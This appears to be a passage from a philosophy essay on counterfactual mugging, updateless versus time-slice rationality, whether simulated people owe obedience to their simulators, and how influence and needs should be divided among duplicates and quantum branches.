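Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes such a case. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

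1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950.

Now that the coin has landed tails, paying just costs her $100. She will never meet Omega again, and Nesov adds that the coin lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches, so almost no branch contains a version of her who benefits. If she had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay, but she first hears of it after the toss.

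According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, an agent who follows causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay, while one who follows updateless decision theory pays. An updateless reasoner follows the policy that looked best before she saw the result of the coin toss.

A variant makes paying look more attractive. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives her $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Always paying gains her $9,900 for certain, while always refusing gains her nothing. But whatever result she sees, refusing saves her $100 and has no effect on what she would have done on the other result.

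The opposing view is time-slice rationality. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that for purposes of rationality, your relation to yourself at other times is no different from your relation to other people. He imagines a teletransporter that destroys a woman's body in New York and builds two duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. To work out what Lefty should believe, we need to know what evidence she has now, but not whether she is the same person as the woman in New York.

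That paper is about belief. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, and uses this to answer arguments that rely on how a rational person would behave over time. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, applies time-slice rationality directly to updateless choice. He treats the woman before the toss and the woman after it as two decision-makers with different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one, she should, and then the later one has nothing left to decide. But merely intending that her later self will pay doesn't bind that later self, any more than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it.

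Hedden expects the objection that separate selves can lose money together. He answers that when a bookmaker exploits someone over time, her earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does what is best given her own beliefs, and neither is irrational, even though both end up worse off. One could say the same about the variant in which Omega always asks for $100. The comparison fits less well there, because both possible women want the same person to be rich, and the one who refuses knows that her way of choosing would have cost her $9,900 on either result.

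Other philosophers think rationality does include some rules that apply over time. Podgorski (2016) defends rules for mental processes, and *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that people should at least fill in the details of their partial plans. Neither kind of rule obviously requires Nesov's woman to pay, because she never had a plan about Omega to fill in or carry out. An updateless reasoner thinks she should follow a plan that she would have made if someone had told her about the game.

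DiGiovanni also points to cases in which nobody existed to make a plan. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, the women from the incubator should do what a shared earlier self would have wanted. That may be a good way for them to coordinate, but they can't be obliged to obey an earlier self who never existed.

What she would have planned also depends on whom she might have met. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is better only if

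(1 − p) × 4,950 > p × 10,000,

which means that p must be below 99/299, or about 33%. The natural reply is that she has met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. But an updateless reasoner chooses a policy from before that meeting, so she needs a view about how likely each predictor was beforehand, and Nesov's story doesn't provide one.

The woman may have a reason to pay that doesn't depend on plans. As in Newcomb's problem, she may be a simulation run by Omega, in which case the real coin may have landed heads. If she cares about the real woman's money, she should pay as long as her credence that she is a simulation and the coin landed heads is above 1/101. She doesn't have this reason if Omega only studies her character.

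Another commenter compared the case to a lottery with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. The sellers come to your house while you are out, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you to pay him back. It seems right to do so because he spent the money on your behalf and will be $100 poorer if you refuse, which means you owe it to Bob rather than to your earlier self.

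An earlier self may still be able to pass obligations on to a later one. Sider imagines a version of Walter Mitty, James Thurber's daydreamer, who lives a dull suburban life by day and fights crime every night. He remembers his days at night but knows nothing of his nights during the day. Sider argues that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, and can regret what he did by day, although Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. The asymmetry is milder in ordinary lives. An old woman's story of her life includes her adolescence, but as an adolescent she hadn't yet adopted that story. Sider concludes that a person's responsibility for what she did earlier need not be as strong as her reason to care about who she will become. A later self might therefore have to meet an earlier self's obligations without having to live as the earlier self wished.

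There is a strong case for following an earlier plan if someone actually made it and other people have relied on it, or if the later self has learned nothing that counts against it, as with the absent-minded driver. The woman in Nesov's example made no promise and has learned that paying will benefit nobody, so she seems entitled to refuse. If she expects to meet more predictors like Omega, she should make a binding commitment now to pay in those future cases.

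### The simulators

If people are running our world as a simulation, they have power over us and may know much that we don't, but neither fact shows that they have a right to our obedience.

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, considers only the simulators' power. He imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which someone in the future runs so that he can attend as a guest. The simulation covers one building and lasts one night, and the simulators may erase the other guests if the visitor leaves. Those guests would be foolish to save for retirement. If they want to live longer, they should make sure the visitor enjoys himself and stays.

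We don't know that we are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the possibility should affect our choices a little. All else equal, he advises people to live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, and keep the famous people around them happy, since a simulator may be playing one of them. He says by "should" he means only what would satisfy ordinary human preferences. People have the same kind of reason to please a possible simulator as a hostage has to please a kidnapper.

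Hanson infers the simulators' motives from the reasons people run simulations now. Simulators who want drama might reward an outrageous life, while those who enjoy playing God might reward a decent one. If both kinds were equally likely and offered equal rewards, the incentives would cancel out, which is the same problem No-mega caused for the policy of paying Omega. But without evidence about the simulators, it is hard to say which kind is more likely.

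Bostrom's (2024) draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes the best case for deference. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate on the largest scale, which might be simulators, advanced civilisations, superintelligent machines or gods. He thinks that such a host may have norms, and that we would have reason to respect them and to build any superintelligence to do the same. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that his argument relies on poorly supported assumptions about what such beings want and whether their thinking would converge.

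One of Bostrom's reasons is that the host may know more about morality than we do. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, beings who know far more than we do about nearly everything else may well know more about these truths. Dr Evil should believe the Philosophy Defense Force about the duplicate for a similar reason. But the Force sent him a message, whereas the simulators have told us nothing. Bostrom accepts that without direct communication, we may be able to learn about their moral views only through our own moral thinking. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer would see a dispute, or postponing some decisions until people know more, and both are good habits even if nobody is simulating us.

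His other reasons come from everyday life. A guest should follow the rules of the house, and a new immigrant should obey the law, even when the rules seem misguided. If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment want the window open, you should respect their wishes, even if you are strong enough to close it. But the guest and the immigrant can find out the rules, and often chose to come. The passengers' wishes matter because they have to sleep there too. If our behaviour affects the simulators, that gives both sides equal reason to consider each other.

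Having created us wouldn't give the simulators a right to rule us either. Bostrom imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could inject a serum that would guarantee it. They might refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. The philosopher David Chalmers goes further in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that even an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good simulator wouldn't be worthy of worship.

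A duty to obey simulators would also apply to most simulators. In the stack of 1,111 populations, 111 run simulations, and 110 of those are themselves simulated. Suppose the people who run our world want us to build monuments and the people who run theirs want us not to. We should build if our duty is to obey whoever is directly above us, but not if it is to obey the highest level and the people two levels up are that level. We have no way of knowing which level is highest, and a loop has no highest level.

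Even simulators on the same level may disagree, as a team might about its own project. Bostrom allows that the host may be anything from unified to openly at war. He suggests that even its opposed members might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting. That would be a reason for us to be generally peaceful and cooperative, but it wouldn't tell us which simulator to obey when they want incompatible things.

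### Numbers and branch weight

Suppose the ten women fall ill, and a doctor has time to take medicine either to the nine duplicates in the east wing or to the original in the west wing. If each woman's life counts equally, the doctor should go east, just as she would for nine strangers, because nine lives are at stake there instead of one, and the nine women's futures will soon differ.

The number of observers is a worse basis for decisions, because people could copy themselves to gain influence. A man in a club of 101 members could make 100 duplicates of himself and outvote the other members by 101 to 100. Other ways of sharing out influence have similar problems. Bostrom lists several that a cosmic order might use, such as one vote for each person, country, civilisation, joule of free energy or computer operation. A vote for each country would encourage countries to split, and a vote for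 each operation would encourage people to run pointless programs. Bostrom warns that we shouldn't insist on the scheme that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different.

The club could make the man and his duplicates share his one vote, so that each had 1/101 of it. If one of them had himself copied again, he would share his fraction with the new duplicate. This rule divides votes by descent, which was a poor way to divide credence among A, B1 and B2, but here it removes any reason to make copies for the sake of votes. It is hard on someone who was copied against her will, because she would have almost no vote. A fairer rule might give each duplicate a full vote after some years of independent life, as long as nobody could use the delay to plan a takeover.

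Needs can't be divided like votes. If the club feeds its members, each of the 101 men needs a whole meal, even though the one who ordered the copying could have foreseen the cost. The club could charge him for the food, but it would be wrong to give each duplicate a hundredth of a meal. The duplicates didn't choose to exist, so the penalty for copying should fall on him.

Branch weight may affect which observer a decision-maker should prepare to help, but it doesn't seem to give that observer priority once the branches have separated. Suppose a quantum measurement will leave a patient in pain on a branch of weight 9/10 and another on a branch of weight 1/10, and a doctor can prepare treatment for only one of the two results. If weight guides her decisions as probability would, she has good reason to prepare for the heavier branch. But it is hard to believe that the patient on the lighter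 branch suffers less, and after the branches separate, only people on his own branch can help him. They all share the same branch weight, so none of them can use it to claim priority over him.

Splitting a branch doesn't increase its weight, so nobody can gain weighted influence by arranging more measurements, although they could still make copies on every branch.

Bostrom gives an example in which the two measures differ. A quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator comes into existence who runs a vast number of simulations. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one unsimulated observer on each result, plus a million simulated ones if the simulator exists. If only one result occurs and we reject SIA, the probability that you are simulated is about 50%. If both occur on branches of weight 1/2, the simulated observers have a total weight of 500,000 and the unsimulated ones a total weight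 of 1, so you should be almost certain that you are simulated. But someone who wants to do the most good for everyone has the same reasons for action either way, because the expected number of simulated observers in the first case is also 500,000.

An observer can become much more likely to be simulated without this giving simulated people as a group a stronger claim to help. A caring measure also doesn't create a claim that others must recognise. For example, Dr Evil's indifference to duplicates gives the duplicate no reason to accept torture.

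### A test for claims of authority

Before accepting a rule that puts one observer first, the candidates can ask who, if anyone, can identify that observer. They can then ask whether they would all accept the rule before learning which of them they were. Bostrom makes the related point that self-interested reasons behind such a "veil of ignorance" may be closer to moral ones than those people have once they know their situation.

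A rule could give the original practical authority without moral priority by letting her decide whether to sell the house but requiring her to share its value equally among the ten women. The solicitor can identify her from the technicians' log. The women have reason to accept the rule, because someone has to sign the papers and none of them loses her share.

Now suppose the rule also says that the nine duplicates must hand over their wages to the original. If each earns $30,000, the original gains $270,000. A woman who doesn't know which of the ten she is expects a change of

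1/10 × 270,000 − 9/10 × 30,000 = 0.

The rule is neutral in purely financial terms, but she should reject it because losing her whole income would hurt her far more than gaining nine extra incomes would help her.

She has to answer after she wakes and before she learns her room number, because the evening before, she knew that she was not a duplicate and might have agreed to any rule that favoured the original. Her answer also assumes that she gives each of the ten equal credence and cares equally about being any of them. Someone who weights the candidates as she likes, which Adlam permits, could accept the rule, although she would probably regret it if she turned out to be a duplicate.

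A rule that simulated people must obey their simulators does worse. Someone who knew that she lived in the stack, but not where, would have a 1,110 in 1,111 chance of being simulated and only about a 1 in 10 chance of belonging to a population that runs simulations. She would have little reason to accept unlimited obedience, though she might accept a rule that simulators must not be cruel. Nobody in the stack could identify the rightful ruler either. If someone rearranged the stars to spell out a command, we could be confident that they had power over our world, but we couldn't tell whether somebody else was simulating them.
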